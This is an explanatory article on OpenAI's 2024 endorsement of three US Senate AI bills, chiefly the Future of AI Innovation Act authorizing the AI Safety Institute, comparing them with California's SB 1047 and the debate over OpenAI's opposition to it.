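# OpenAI's 2024 endorsement of the Future of AI Innovation Act and two related Senate bills

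## The endorsement of July 2024 and its setting

On 30 July 2024 OpenAI endorsed three bills before the United States Senate. The main one, the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178), would have given the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models and writes guidance for their developers, a basis in law. The CREATE AI Act (S. 2714) would have set up shared computing power and data for researchers and students, and the NSF AI Education Act (S. 4394) would have paid for scholarships and training through the National Science Foundation. Three weeks later OpenAI cited these endorsements in a letter opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most expensive AI models.

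Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, announced the endorsement in a LinkedIn post. She said that government has a role in making AI both safe and accessible. Watson (2024), in *OpenAI supports key senate bills shaping AI regulation*, quoted her as writing that OpenAI had "consistently supported" the institute's mission, and that the Future of AI Innovation Act would give congressional backing to its work to reduce the risks of AI. Louisy (2024), in *OpenAI endorses three US Senate bills that could shape AI policy*, paraphrased her as saying that the CREATE AI Act would widen access to research resources so that more people shared in the gains, and that the NSF AI Education Act would strengthen the AI workforce by funding teaching.

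### An institute without a statute

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a non-regulatory agency of the US Commerce Department that has worked on measurement and technical standards for more than 120 years. It has no power to fine a company or forbid a product. Its guidance on AI consists of voluntary standards, published technical practices that no one is legally required to follow. Louisy's article described the institute as helping to "develop and enforce" best practices, but NIST only helps develop them and has no power to enforce them.

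The AI Safety Institute was created within NIST by executive action. President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023. Vice President Kamala Harris then announced the institute at the UK's AI Safety Summit, and NIST formally established it early in 2024, according to Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*. Its task was to develop tests, evaluations and guidelines for advanced AI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Much of that work concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, though each law or bill sets its own threshold. The institute was still very new when Makanju wrote. The Commerce Department had released the institute's first public draft guidance only on 26 July, according to a NIST bulletin.

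Congress had not passed a law establishing the institute. Such a law, called an authorization, sets up a body or programme and defines its powers. Congress normally provides money separately, through an appropriation, so a body can have one without the other. An authorization mainly changes who can abolish the body. A president can revoke a predecessor's order, and a commerce secretary can close, merge or rename an office that exists only because an earlier secretary wanted it. Once a statute requires the office, abolishing it takes another statute.

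This was a real concern in the summer of 2024. DLA Piper, a law firm that has lobbied for OpenAI, reported in *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024) that the Republican platform pledged to repeal Biden's order. It also reported that Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, said he expected Donald Trump to rescind the order if re-elected. In 2025, the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

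The dispute that followed the endorsement also depends on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same subject. Broadly, a federal statute displaces state law only if Congress intends it to, expressly or by implication, or if the state law conflicts with it. A federal scheme of voluntary standards would therefore ordinarily leave California free to pass binding ones. OpenAI later gave an example of the alternative. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 the company's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government and warned of "overly burdensome state laws".

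### From April to July

Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and Todd Young, a Republican member, introduced S. 4178 on 18 April 2024. Axios reported that the bill would let the institute hire full-time staff and develop standards for the performance, transparency and evaluation of AI. Its sponsors presented it largely as a way to stay ahead of other countries. In the committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI*, Cantwell promised decades of American leadership, and Democrat John Hickenlooper said the institute could do its work without the country losing its lead. Makanju emphasized risk, which was one part of the sponsors' case, but probably not the part that had won over the Republican cosponsors.

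The committee had scheduled S. 4178 and the CREATE AI Act for a May markup, the session at which a committee amends bills and votes on them, but then pulled both from the agenda, according to DLA Piper. Axios' *OpenAI endorses bill banning deceptive AI in election ads* (2024) reports that OpenAI endorsed Senator Amy Klobuchar's Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act that same month, a day before the Senate Rules Committee was to consider it. The bill would have banned purposely misleading AI-made material about federal candidates in political advertising. OpenAI was therefore willing to support a prohibition, at least one that applied to political advertising and did not restrict the building of models.

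In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's team for controlling highly capable future systems, resigned within hours of each other. Leike said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as VentureBeat recalled that summer. The press then reported on hurried safety tests and on exit agreements that restrained former employees from criticising the company.

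On 22 July, Senator Brian Schatz and four colleagues sent Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, a letter with twelve questions and requested answers by 13 August (U.S. Senate, 2024). They asked whether OpenAI would honour its promise to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research, and whether it would drop contract terms that could punish employees for raising concerns. The ninth question was whether OpenAI would commit to letting government agencies test its next foundation model (a large general-purpose model on which other products are built) before release. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) was separately looking into the employment agreements, and his staff asked OpenAI for records on 19 July and again on 29 July.

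Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico was one of Schatz's four co-signatories on the letter to Altman. A week after signing it, he became a cosponsor of S. 4178, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*.

### The coalition letter of 29 July

The day before Makanju's post, more than 45 organisations, including OpenAI, asked Congress in a joint letter to authorize the institute. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy nonprofit, and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, organised the letter, which was addressed to the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee and the House science committee. Gastfriend (2024), in *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress*, wrote that the organisers issued it ahead of the Senate committee's session that week.

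The signatories argued first that voluntary standards would encourage businesses to adopt AI. Many businesses, they wrote, see its potential but hold back because they fear something will go wrong when they use it. Standards would reduce that fear, especially for firms outside the technology industry that cannot devise their own tests. As a precedent, they cited NIST's Privacy Framework, a voluntary tool that some adopters had turned into a selling point with customers. They also argued that other countries, friendly and hostile, were building their own measures and testing facilities for AI, and that without such an institute the United States might lose its lead in setting standards.

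Safety was part of both arguments, mostly as a means to other goals. The signatories praised the institute's early work on red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its faults), cybersecurity and capability evaluation, which they presented as reducing risk for business as well as the public. They also cited NIST's lack of regulatory authority and its long record of working with companies as points in its favor.

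That last point helps to explain how wide the coalition was. OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir signed alongside the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, which campaign for stricter control of AI. Google and Anthropic, two of OpenAI's main rivals, were not on the list. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice were also sponsoring SB 1047 in California at the time, where a bill's sponsors are the outside organisations that propose and promote it. The Future of Life Institute supported the bill.

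These groups saw an authorized institute as a first step. The Center for AI Policy, another signatory, came close to saying this when it welcomed the senators' questions to Altman. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, complained that the public had been relying on voluntary commitments "which have not always been honored", and the group called for comprehensive legislation. A company that hoped to avoid binding rules could also sign, because a voluntary institute was compatible with either aim. OpenAI's signature is therefore good evidence that it wanted the institute to last, but almost no evidence of its views on mandatory rules.

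### The vote of 31 July and the promise of early access

The Senate Commerce Committee approved all three endorsed bills on Wednesday 31 July 2024, though Watson had reported that two of them were due before it that day. The committee's *Executive Session* (2024), the official record of the day, shows that S. 4178 and S. 4394 passed by voice vote and S. 2714 passed by 19 votes to 7.

The voice vote on S. 4178 hid some disagreement. DLA Piper reported that Cruz tried to strike the provision establishing the institute and to bar the president from any regulation or oversight of the AI industry that Congress had not explicitly authorized. Both attempts failed. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*, Cantwell described an institute already working on voluntary guidelines and tests. The main opposition in committee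 therefore came from a senator who thought the bill gave government too large a role, and OpenAI took the opposite side by endorsing it.

The committee approved ten AI bills that day. In *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024), the law firm Mintz judged that only one of them, the Take It Down Act against non-consensual intimate images, would have changed substantive law. This is slightly oversimplified, because Mintz's summary of another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, includes disclosure and reporting duties for high-impact AI systems. But none of the three bills that OpenAI endorsed would have changed substantive law.

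On the same Wednesday, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered the five senators. He reaffirmed the 20 percent promise, now spread over multiple years, and said the company would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual. Altman then wrote on X, in a post quoted by NDTV, that OpenAI had been working with the institute on an agreement to give it early access to the next foundation model, so that the two could "push forward the science of AI evaluations". He offered access and joint research but did not promise to hold back a model that tested badly, although VentureBeat presented the agreement as a safety check that the next model would have to go through first.

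The agreement followed on 29 August, with a matching one for Anthropic. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding under which the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, study their capabilities and risks, and work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, pointed out that such memoranda are not legally binding. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) reported the news alongside the growing push for regulation, citing California's bill as the example.

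### Why OpenAI endorsed the bills

OpenAI's conduct supports Makanju's explanation that the company believed in the institute. OpenAI belonged to the institute's consortium of outside organisations, it was negotiating model access before the committee voted, and it signed the agreement within a month. It had also made a similar arrangement with the British government. The commitment was limited, since the agreement was a non-binding memorandum that OpenAI could have left at any time, but it still meant showing unreleased models to government testers, which no law then required.

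Watson added that the endorsement earned goodwill with lawmakers at a time when OpenAI could expect closer scrutiny. The timing is consistent with this. Within ten days OpenAI received the senators' questions, signed the coalition letter, endorsed the bills and sent its reply, and VentureBeat listed the partnership with the institute among the steps Kwon cited in that reply. Altman's promise also came close to a yes to the senators' ninth question. But no document links the endorsement to the senators' letter. The committee chose the date of the markup, and OpenAI had endorsed Klobuchar's bill on the eve of a markup in May, before the senators wrote. A company that times its support to committee votes would be expected to endorse the bills on 30 July with or without a letter from Schatz.

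Other commentators saw a bid for influence. McKay suggested in *OpenAI Backs Three Key Senate AI Bills* that OpenAI might hope to head off more restrictive legislation, and that rules shaped this way could favour established companies over small ones. In *OpenAI to Provide Government with Early Access to Next Foundation Model*, McKay raised the risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the body meant to oversee it, and noted that OpenAI spent $260,000 on lobbying in all of 2023 and $800,000 in the first half of 2024. OpenAI's team of contract lobbyists grew from three to fifteen over the same period, according to *AI Lobby Expands*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

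The lobbying figures are limited evidence because disclosure forms list the subjects on which a company lobbied but not the positions it took, as *AI Lobby Expands* cautioned. Axios (2024) reported that OpenAI's spending fell slightly, from $460,000 in the second quarter to $430,000 in the third, the quarter of the endorsement. Microsoft spent $2.5 million that quarter. "Several filings" from the third quarter mentioned S. 4178 and the CREATE AI Act, but Axios did not say whose they were.

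The link to the CREATE AI Act is stronger. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists one team of outside lobbyists that reported work on four bills. These include the CREATE AI Act and Klobuchar's election bill, both of which OpenAI endorsed, but not S. 4178. One of the lobbyists, Tony Samp, had been a senior policy adviser to Martin Heinrich, the senator who sponsored the CREATE AI Act.

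The coalition letter is better evidence of a wish for influence. In it, OpenAI and the other signatories openly told Congress that a statutory institute would let companies of all sizes keep a voice in drafting the standards, and that American innovators were the best people to say which guidelines were practical. The inclusion of small firms counts somewhat against McKay's worry about incumbents, though a company with fifteen lobbyists will find it easier to use that voice. There was no direct evidence in July on whether OpenAI wanted voluntary federal standards in place of binding law, because neither the letter nor the three bills required it to choose.

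## What the three bills would have done

S. 4178 would have given federal agencies a long list of tasks and placed no duties on the companies that build AI models. The official print of December 2024, U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), contains two quite different versions of the bill. Cantwell and Young introduced the first in April 2024, and on 31 July the Commerce Committee adopted the second as a substitute, an amendment that replaces a bill's entire text.

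When OpenAI endorsed the bill on 30 July, the April text was still current. The committee ordered the substitute reported the next day, according to LegiScan's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). OpenAI may have known roughly what was coming, because Cantwell and Young proposed the substitute themselves (U.S. Senate, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*, 2024) and senators often circulate such drafts before a markup. It is unclear whether OpenAI did know, so the April text is the safer guide to what it endorsed.

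### The institute in the April text

Section 101 would have given the under secretary of commerce who heads NIST one year to establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute. The institute would have helped companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. Its mission would also have extended beyond safety to helping the federal government adopt AI and promoting an industry in which "companies of all sizes can succeed and thrive".

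The institute's listed functions were closer to what people usually mean by AI safety. It would have researched ways to measure a model's safety, security and limitations. With outside partners, it would have run regular capability evaluations, including red-teaming where its director saw fit. It would also have studied how foundation models behave after someone else retrains or fine-tunes them (trains them further for a narrower purpose), which can weaken their safeguards. Its voluntary guidelines would have covered finding vulnerabilities in models, labelling AI-generated content and tracking incidents in which AI caused harm.

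NIST would also have had to set up a consortium of companies, universities, federal laboratories and civil society groups, and consult it at least once a quarter. NIST already had such a consortium, which included OpenAI, but no statute required the consultation. This clause comes closest to the say in drafting standards that the coalition letter had described to Congress.

The bill would have let the institute's director seek and accept gifts from public and private sources, except foreign governments. It did not bar gifts from AI companies, but it required the director to avoid conflicts of interest and any "appearance of impropriety", which would have been difficult if the institute accepted a donation from OpenAI while testing its models.

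### Testbeds and voluntary testing

Section 102 dealt with testbeds, facilities equipped for rigorous and repeatable testing. NIST would have had 180 days to start a programme with the Energy Department's national laboratories, the National Science Foundation and private companies. The laboratories have advanced computers and can do classified work, which is useful for some of the most serious tests. For example, judging whether a model gives real help with a nuclear weapon takes people who know how such weapons work and are allowed to discuss it.

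The programme would have given priority to the security risks an AI system could pose. The bill named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, threats to critical infrastructure and energy, weaknesses in AI software, and "autonomous offensive cyber capabilities", meaning a system's ability to attack computer networks without a person directing each step. Officials would also have had to consider how the tests would apply to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as those used for gene synthesis. SB 1047 would have required developers to take precautions against much the same dangers.

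S. 4178 gave the government no way to make a developer take part. Section 102(i) offered vendors of foundation models "the opportunity to voluntarily test" them. Under section 102(j), nothing in the testbed provisions would "require a person to disclose any information", including trade secrets and confidential business information. Section 101(i) denied NIST's director "any enforcement authority that was not in effect on the day before" the bill became law. Since NIST had no power to enforce AI standards in 2024, it would still have had none under the bill.

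A developer that declined a test would therefore have faced no penalty. The institute could still have examined the developer's model after release, because section 101 allowed evaluations based on public information as well as information companies volunteered. But it could not have demanded an unreleased model, the training data or the results of the company's own tests.

If a developer took the test and its model did badly, for example by giving substantial help to someone making a pathogen, the developer could still have released the model the next day. The April text directed officials to set performance criteria for particular uses of foundation models, but attached no consequence to missing them. Officials could have published "public-facing reports" of the findings if they thought it appropriate. The only sanction would have been bad publicity, unless another agency with its own powers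 acted on the report. OpenAI, which was already negotiating to give the institute early access to its next model, conceded very little by endorsing these terms.

The substitute kept this design. The Congressional Budget Office's *Legislation Ordered Reported by the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation* (2024) lists S. 4178 as containing no mandates, the office's term for enforceable duties on state, local or tribal governments or the private sector.

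### The committee's changes

The committee's text narrowed the institute's safety work. It reduced the mission to helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessment, and it changed "safe" development to "reliable and secure" development in the description of the institute's guidance. It also removed research into measuring safety and the tracking of harmful incidents from the list of functions, and changed the institute's role in red-teaming to "supporting" it. Because the new list opened with the word "include", NIST could have continued the omitted work, but the law would no longer have required it. The text was more pointed about one risk, requiring officials to consider whether models trained on biological data could contribute to a pandemic or a biological weapon.

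The substitute would have given companies more protection for the material they submitted. The Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request federal records, already lets agencies withhold trade secrets, but the agency has to judge whether a document qualifies. The substitute would have let the company decide what was confidential. Only the company and the institute could then have seen that material, although NIST could have released aggregated information with identifying details removed. The substitute also dropped the provision for public reports on foundation models. A similar rule in the testbed section limited access to the company and NIST. Read literally, it would have shut out the Energy Department laboratories that were supposed to help run the tests.

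The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table*, published in November 2024, compares the substitute with a rival House bill. It describes the confidentiality rule as suitable for a voluntary scheme but recommends an exception so that the AI Safety Institute could warn the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. This is sensible because, without the exception, the AI Safety Institute could have learned from a company's files that a model was dangerous without having a clear right to show those files to the agencies best placed to respond.

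The testbed programme would now have ended seven years after enactment. The national laboratories would also have had to charge other agencies for using their computers and staff, unless the government waived the requirement. NIST would therefore have needed money for the tests, and the bill provided none.

The committee replaced the institute's power to accept gifts with a nonprofit Foundation for Standards and Metrology, which could raise private donations and pass money to NIST. According to the Future of Life Institute, Young proposed this change in an amendment. The foundation would have had to name its donors each year and limit their control over how it used their money. The Future of Life Institute still feared that corporate donors would influence which research was chosen, and that Congress would treat donations as a reason to appropriate less. It asked for a rule that donations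 come on top of public funding.

Both versions directed the government to seek alliances with like-minded countries on AI standards. An amendment that the Future of Life Institute attributes to Republican Senator Ted Budd would have barred China from these alliances until the US Trade Representative found that China had kept the commitments it made when it joined the World Trade Organization. Even then, officials would have had to justify any cooperation to Congress. The Future of Life Institute thought the security concern was legitimate but the rule was too rigid, because safety standards may need the agreement of every country that builds advanced AI. It wanted the head of the AI Safety Institute to have discretion to hold technical talks with China on critical safety questions.

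Cruz failed to remove the institute from the bill, but he secured section 304, which would have required the president, within seven days of enactment, to forbid any federal agency to "require, recommend, promote, or encourage" thirteen listed ideas. Nine concern race and sex in general, such as the idea that the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist. The other four concern AI. Agencies could no longer have recommended that developers design systems to prevent disparate impacts (worse average outcomes for one group than another), adjust their data for that purpose, or assess such impacts before deployment. They also could not have recommended that agencies check developers' data against an official view of bias or misinformation.

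Section 304 would have bound federal agencies, not AI companies. It covered guidance as well as rules, so it would have applied to the AI Safety Institute's voluntary standards. The April text had provided for tests of bias in foundation models, which the substitute dropped. The Future of Life Institute called the restriction problematic because it could stop agencies, including the AI Safety Institute, from doing valuable research. Nothing suggests that OpenAI asked for the restriction.

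### Staff, money and the House alternative

NIST has a special authority to appoint "critical technical experts" and set their pay outside the normal hiring process. Both versions of S. 4178 would have raised the limit on these appointments from 15 to 30 across NIST and extended the authority to the end of 2035. In the April text, these experts were in addition to as many full-time employees as the director considered appropriate. The substitute dropped that sentence but set no limit on the institute's ordinary hiring. The Future of Life Institute treated 30 as the whole staff and called it "extremely restrictive", but the text does not support that criticism.

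Its complaint about money is better founded. Neither version of the bill authorized money for the institute. The substitute let NIST transfer between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year to the new foundation, from funds Congress had authorized in an earlier law. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would not affect direct spending, but did not estimate its cost in later appropriations. NIST would have had to run the institute from its general budget or ask Congress for more money.

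The House science committee had its own bill, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497), which would have set up a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability within NIST. The bill would have authorized $10 million and extended the special hiring authority from 2027 to 2029, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024).

| | S. 4178, April text | S. 4178, substitute | H.R. 9497 |
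|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for setting up the body | One year | 90 days | None |
| Special hires across NIST | 30, until end of 2035 | 30, until end of 2035 | 15, until 2029 |
| Money authorized for the body | None | None | $10 million for fiscal 2025 |
| Testbed programme | No end date | Seven years | None |
| Rule on companies' information | No duty to disclose under the testbed programme | Same, plus confidentiality | No use in regulating the company that supplied it |
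| Expiry of the body's legal basis | None | None | Six years |

Under the House rule on companies' information, if a developer had given the centre test results showing that its model could help an amateur attack a power grid, no federal or state authority could have used those results to regulate the developer's activities. The argument for such a rule is that companies will tell a voluntary tester more if they know the information cannot be used against them. The Future of Life Institute called the rule "highly risky" because it would apply even where the information revealed a danger that needed urgent action. The rule would also have applied to California, but it would not have stopped a state from imposing its own duties and collecting its own evidence.

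S. 4178 had no such rule. The substitute's confidentiality clause would have had part of the same effect by keeping files from regulators, but it covered only what a company considered confidential.

OpenAI also endorsed the House bill. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists OpenAI as a supporter, along with Anthropic and Google. The list also includes the Center for AI Policy, which wanted comprehensive legislation, so an endorsement is weak evidence that a supporter favoured the limit on regulatory use.

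The Future of Life Institute preferred the House bill's mission, which explicitly named safety and security, and its more direct language about leading the development of testing standards. It preferred the Senate bill's fuller approach to evaluation, its testbeds, its work on AI-generated content and its firm deadline. It faulted the Senate substitute for not specifying who would lead the institute, and considered $10 million too little for the House centre. S. 4178 would also have required a study of regulations that hold back AI innovation, and the Future of Life Institute wanted it to cover gaps in regulation as well. Its most basic objection was that both bills relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily, which was likely to limit what either body could achieve.

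### The CREATE AI Act and the NSF AI Education Act

The CREATE AI Act (S. 2714 in the Senate, H.R. 5077 in the House) would have established the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data, as Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science Space and Technology Committee* reports. Academic researchers stood to gain most, because few universities can afford the computing power that large AI companies use. The National Science Foundation was already running a pilot under Biden's executive order, so the act, like S. 4178, would have given a legal basis to an existing program that a later president could otherwise close.

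The Senate measure was similarly weak on funding, as DLA Piper (2024) reported that it did not include the funding authorization. The same article quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren on the House committee's amendment, which gave the foundation more flexibility in running the programme and encouraged it to find partners outside the federal government. The amendment also encouraged outreach to groups that have historically had little presence in science and engineering.

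The NSF AI Education Act (S. 4394, with a House counterpart, H.R. 9402) would have provided scholarships for students and training for teachers. The House version supported education and professional development in AI through the National Science Foundation, according to beSpacific. AI companies could have benefited indirectly from a larger supply of trained workers, which fits Makanju's argument that the bill would strengthen the workforce.

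Neither bill would have regulated AI models, and Mintz did not consider either a change to substantive law. OpenAI could support both without accepting any limit on how it built or released its systems.

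## California's SB 1047 and the charge of inconsistency, August and September 2024

Unlike the three federal bills, SB 1047 would have placed legal duties on the companies that build the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The California Assembly passed it on 28 August, and the state Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Wiener's office.

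### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have reset the computing thresholds each year, but it could not have lowered the cost thresholds.

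The bill targeted "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Mass casualties or damage on that scale also counted if a model caused them while acting with little human supervision and doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

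Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to describe the developer's tests and the conditions for a shutdown. The developer would also have had to publish the protocol, with trade secrets and similar material redacted, and show the attorney general the full version on request. The shutdown requirement covered only models the developer controlled, so it excluded copies that other people had downloaded.

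Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to implement safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. An earlier version had required "reasonable assurance", which critics misread as a demand for proof of safety. Legislators replaced that phrase with "reasonable care" in the final amendments, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*.

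Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, file a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior executive, and from 2026 hire an independent auditor every year. The bill would have barred them from preventing employees from reporting concerns about critical harm to the attorney general or the state labor commissioner, or punishing them for doing so.

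The attorney general could have sued over any violation and asked a court for damages or an order to stop. Fines for breaking the safety rules would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. They were capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported that the August amendments stopped the attorney general from suing for negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. That overstates the change, because the final text limited the fines but let the attorney general seek a court order before anyone was hurt.

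SB 1047 also relied on the federal institute that S. 4178 would have put into law. The bill required developers to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and NIST, and it required California's guidance and audit rules to be consistent with that federal guidance. A permanent federal institute would therefore have made SB 1047 easier to apply.

### Kwon's letter of 21 August

OpenAI (2024) explained its opposition in a letter to Wiener signed by Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. Kwon wrote that the company shared the aim of developing frontier models safely and supported the intent behind some of the bill's provisions, but he argued that the federal government, rather than California, should regulate these models.

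Kwon first argued from national security. He said that federal agencies, including NIST, its AI Safety Institute and the intelligence services, have the expertise to judge whether a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, and that they can deal with other governments. If states competed for the few people with these skills, he argued, they would spread that expertise too thinly. The concern is fair, since few people understand both AI and biological weapons, but SB 1047 would have needed few of them. Its Board of Frontier Models would have had nine members, one of them a weapons expert, and the bill left the testing to developers and their auditors.

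Kwon also warned of a patchwork of state laws and argued that a single federal policy would encourage innovation and help the United States lead in setting global standards. SB 1047 partly addressed this concern, since it would not have applied where federal law preempted it, and Congress could have replaced it at any time. Until Congress acted, though, other states could have passed different rules, and a company releasing one model nationwide would have had to follow them all.

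Kwon also said in the letter that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. He quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, so a company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters. A company could still have avoided the bill by withholding a model from Californians, but it would have given up a very large market.

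Finally, Kwon argued that federal lawmakers were already acting. He wrote that they had presented "a series of bills to regulate frontier AI models", and gave S. 4178 as his example, followed by the other two bills OpenAI had endorsed. This description of S. 4178 is misleading, because the bill set no binding rules for developers and gave NIST no new enforcement power. "Regulate" can loosely cover voluntary standards, and Kwon correctly added that the bill gave congressional backing to the institute. But he was arguing to the sponsor of a binding bill that Congress should regulate instead, and he did not mention that the standards in his main example were voluntary.

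Kwon was also imprecise about the executive branch. He wrote that OpenAI had "signed on to" Biden's executive order on AI, but companies do not sign executive orders. As he explained earlier in the letter, OpenAI had made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, months before the order.

He did leave some subjects to the states, including bias in hiring, deepfakes, and the construction of data centers and power plants. OpenAI therefore opposed state regulation of frontier models but was open to other state laws on AI.

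### A dangerous model under each bill

Suppose a developer spends $200 million on computing to train a model. A month before release, the developer's testers find that the model can guide someone with little training through making a pathogen that could kill thousands of people, and that the information it gives is hard to find elsewhere.

Under S. 4178, the developer could have kept its finding of danger to itself or offered the model to the institute, whose testers might have confirmed the danger and suggested safeguards. Either way, the developer could have released the model on schedule, because nothing in the bill would have let an official order a delay. OpenAI's August testing agreement with the institute didn't give the government power to block a release either.

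Under SB 1047, the developer would already have published a protocol committing it to test for this danger. It would have had to record the result and take reasonable care to fix the problem, for example by training the model to refuse such requests and checking that users could not easily bypass the refusals. If the fix worked well enough, the developer could have released the model. If an unreasonable risk remained, release would have been illegal, and the attorney general could have asked a court to block it. A developer that released the model anyway and created an imminent threat to public safety would have faced a fine of up to $20 million, or $60 million for a repeat violation, as well as possible damages.

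SB 1047 was also weak here, because no agency had to approve a release and the developer would have been the first to judge whether the risk was unreasonable. The bill did not clearly require the developer to tell the state about a bad test result. Its 72-hour reporting rule covered events such as the theft of a model or the failure of its controls, and the first compliance statement could be filed up to 30 days after release. The attorney general would probably have learned of a bad result in time only if the developer or one of its employees reported it. The whistleblower protections were therefore one of the most important parts of the bill, and S. 4178 had no comparable protections.

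### The critics

Senator Scott Wiener answered Kwon's letter the same day. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), he said that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". This is nearly right. Kwon mentioned the safety protocols, the attorney general and the new board, but he objected to a state running the system and did not fault any particular duty. Wiener also took the lack of criticism as an apparent admission that the core provisions were reasonable and workable. A lack of criticism does not establish such an admission, though OpenAI had already promised to do much of the same testing.

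Wiener agreed that a federal law would be better but doubted that Congress would pass one. If California had followed OpenAI's reasoning and waited for Congress, he said, it would never have passed its data privacy law, and its residents would still have no protection for their data. On national security, he cited endorsements of SB 1047 from John Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense for weapons of mass destruction. He did not mention S. 4178 or the other two bills OpenAI had endorsed.

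Two former OpenAI employees addressed the federal bills in a letter to California's leaders on 22 August. William Saunders had worked on the technical staff and Daniel Kokotajlo on policy, and both had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI responsibly. Their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024) called the federal efforts and proposed legislation OpenAI referred to "woefully inadequate". They wrote that these measures did not protect whistleblowers and did nothing to stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause catastrophic harm. They concluded that the measures were "not a substitute for SB 1047, and OpenAI knows as much".

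Their description fits S. 4178, as the pathogen example shows. The claim about what OpenAI knew is harder to support. Kwon never wrote that the endorsed bills imposed the same duties as SB 1047, although he offered them as a reason to leave the matter to Congress. Saunders and Kokotajlo also overstated their case by writing that Congress had explicitly refused to pass meaningful AI regulation. The article they linked to was about one House Republican leader, Steve Scalise.

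They also made a broader charge against Sam Altman, writing that he had repeatedly called for regulation and "now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". His best-known call for regulation came on 16 May 2023, when he testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Senator Lindsey Graham suggested an agency that could issue licenses and put a company out of business by revoking them. Altman replied that this should clearly be part of an agency's powers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. When Senator John Kennedy asked what he would do, Altman proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", as quoted in Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*.

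Licensing would have been stricter than SB 1047, which let developers release models without anyone's permission. Wiener made this point before OpenAI declared its opposition, telling Lofgren on 11 August that his bill avoided the more invasive approach Altman had recommended (Wiener, 2024, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*).

A company can favor strict federal licensing and oppose a milder state law without contradicting itself. Altman was speaking to the US Senate about a national agency, and Kwon also wanted national rules. But this does not explain why Kwon, in a letter about how the country should regulate frontier models, cited a voluntary scheme and never mentioned licensing. OpenAI may have thought that licensing had no chance in Congress and backed the bills that did. Even so, by August 2024 it was publicly asking for much less than Altman had in 2023.

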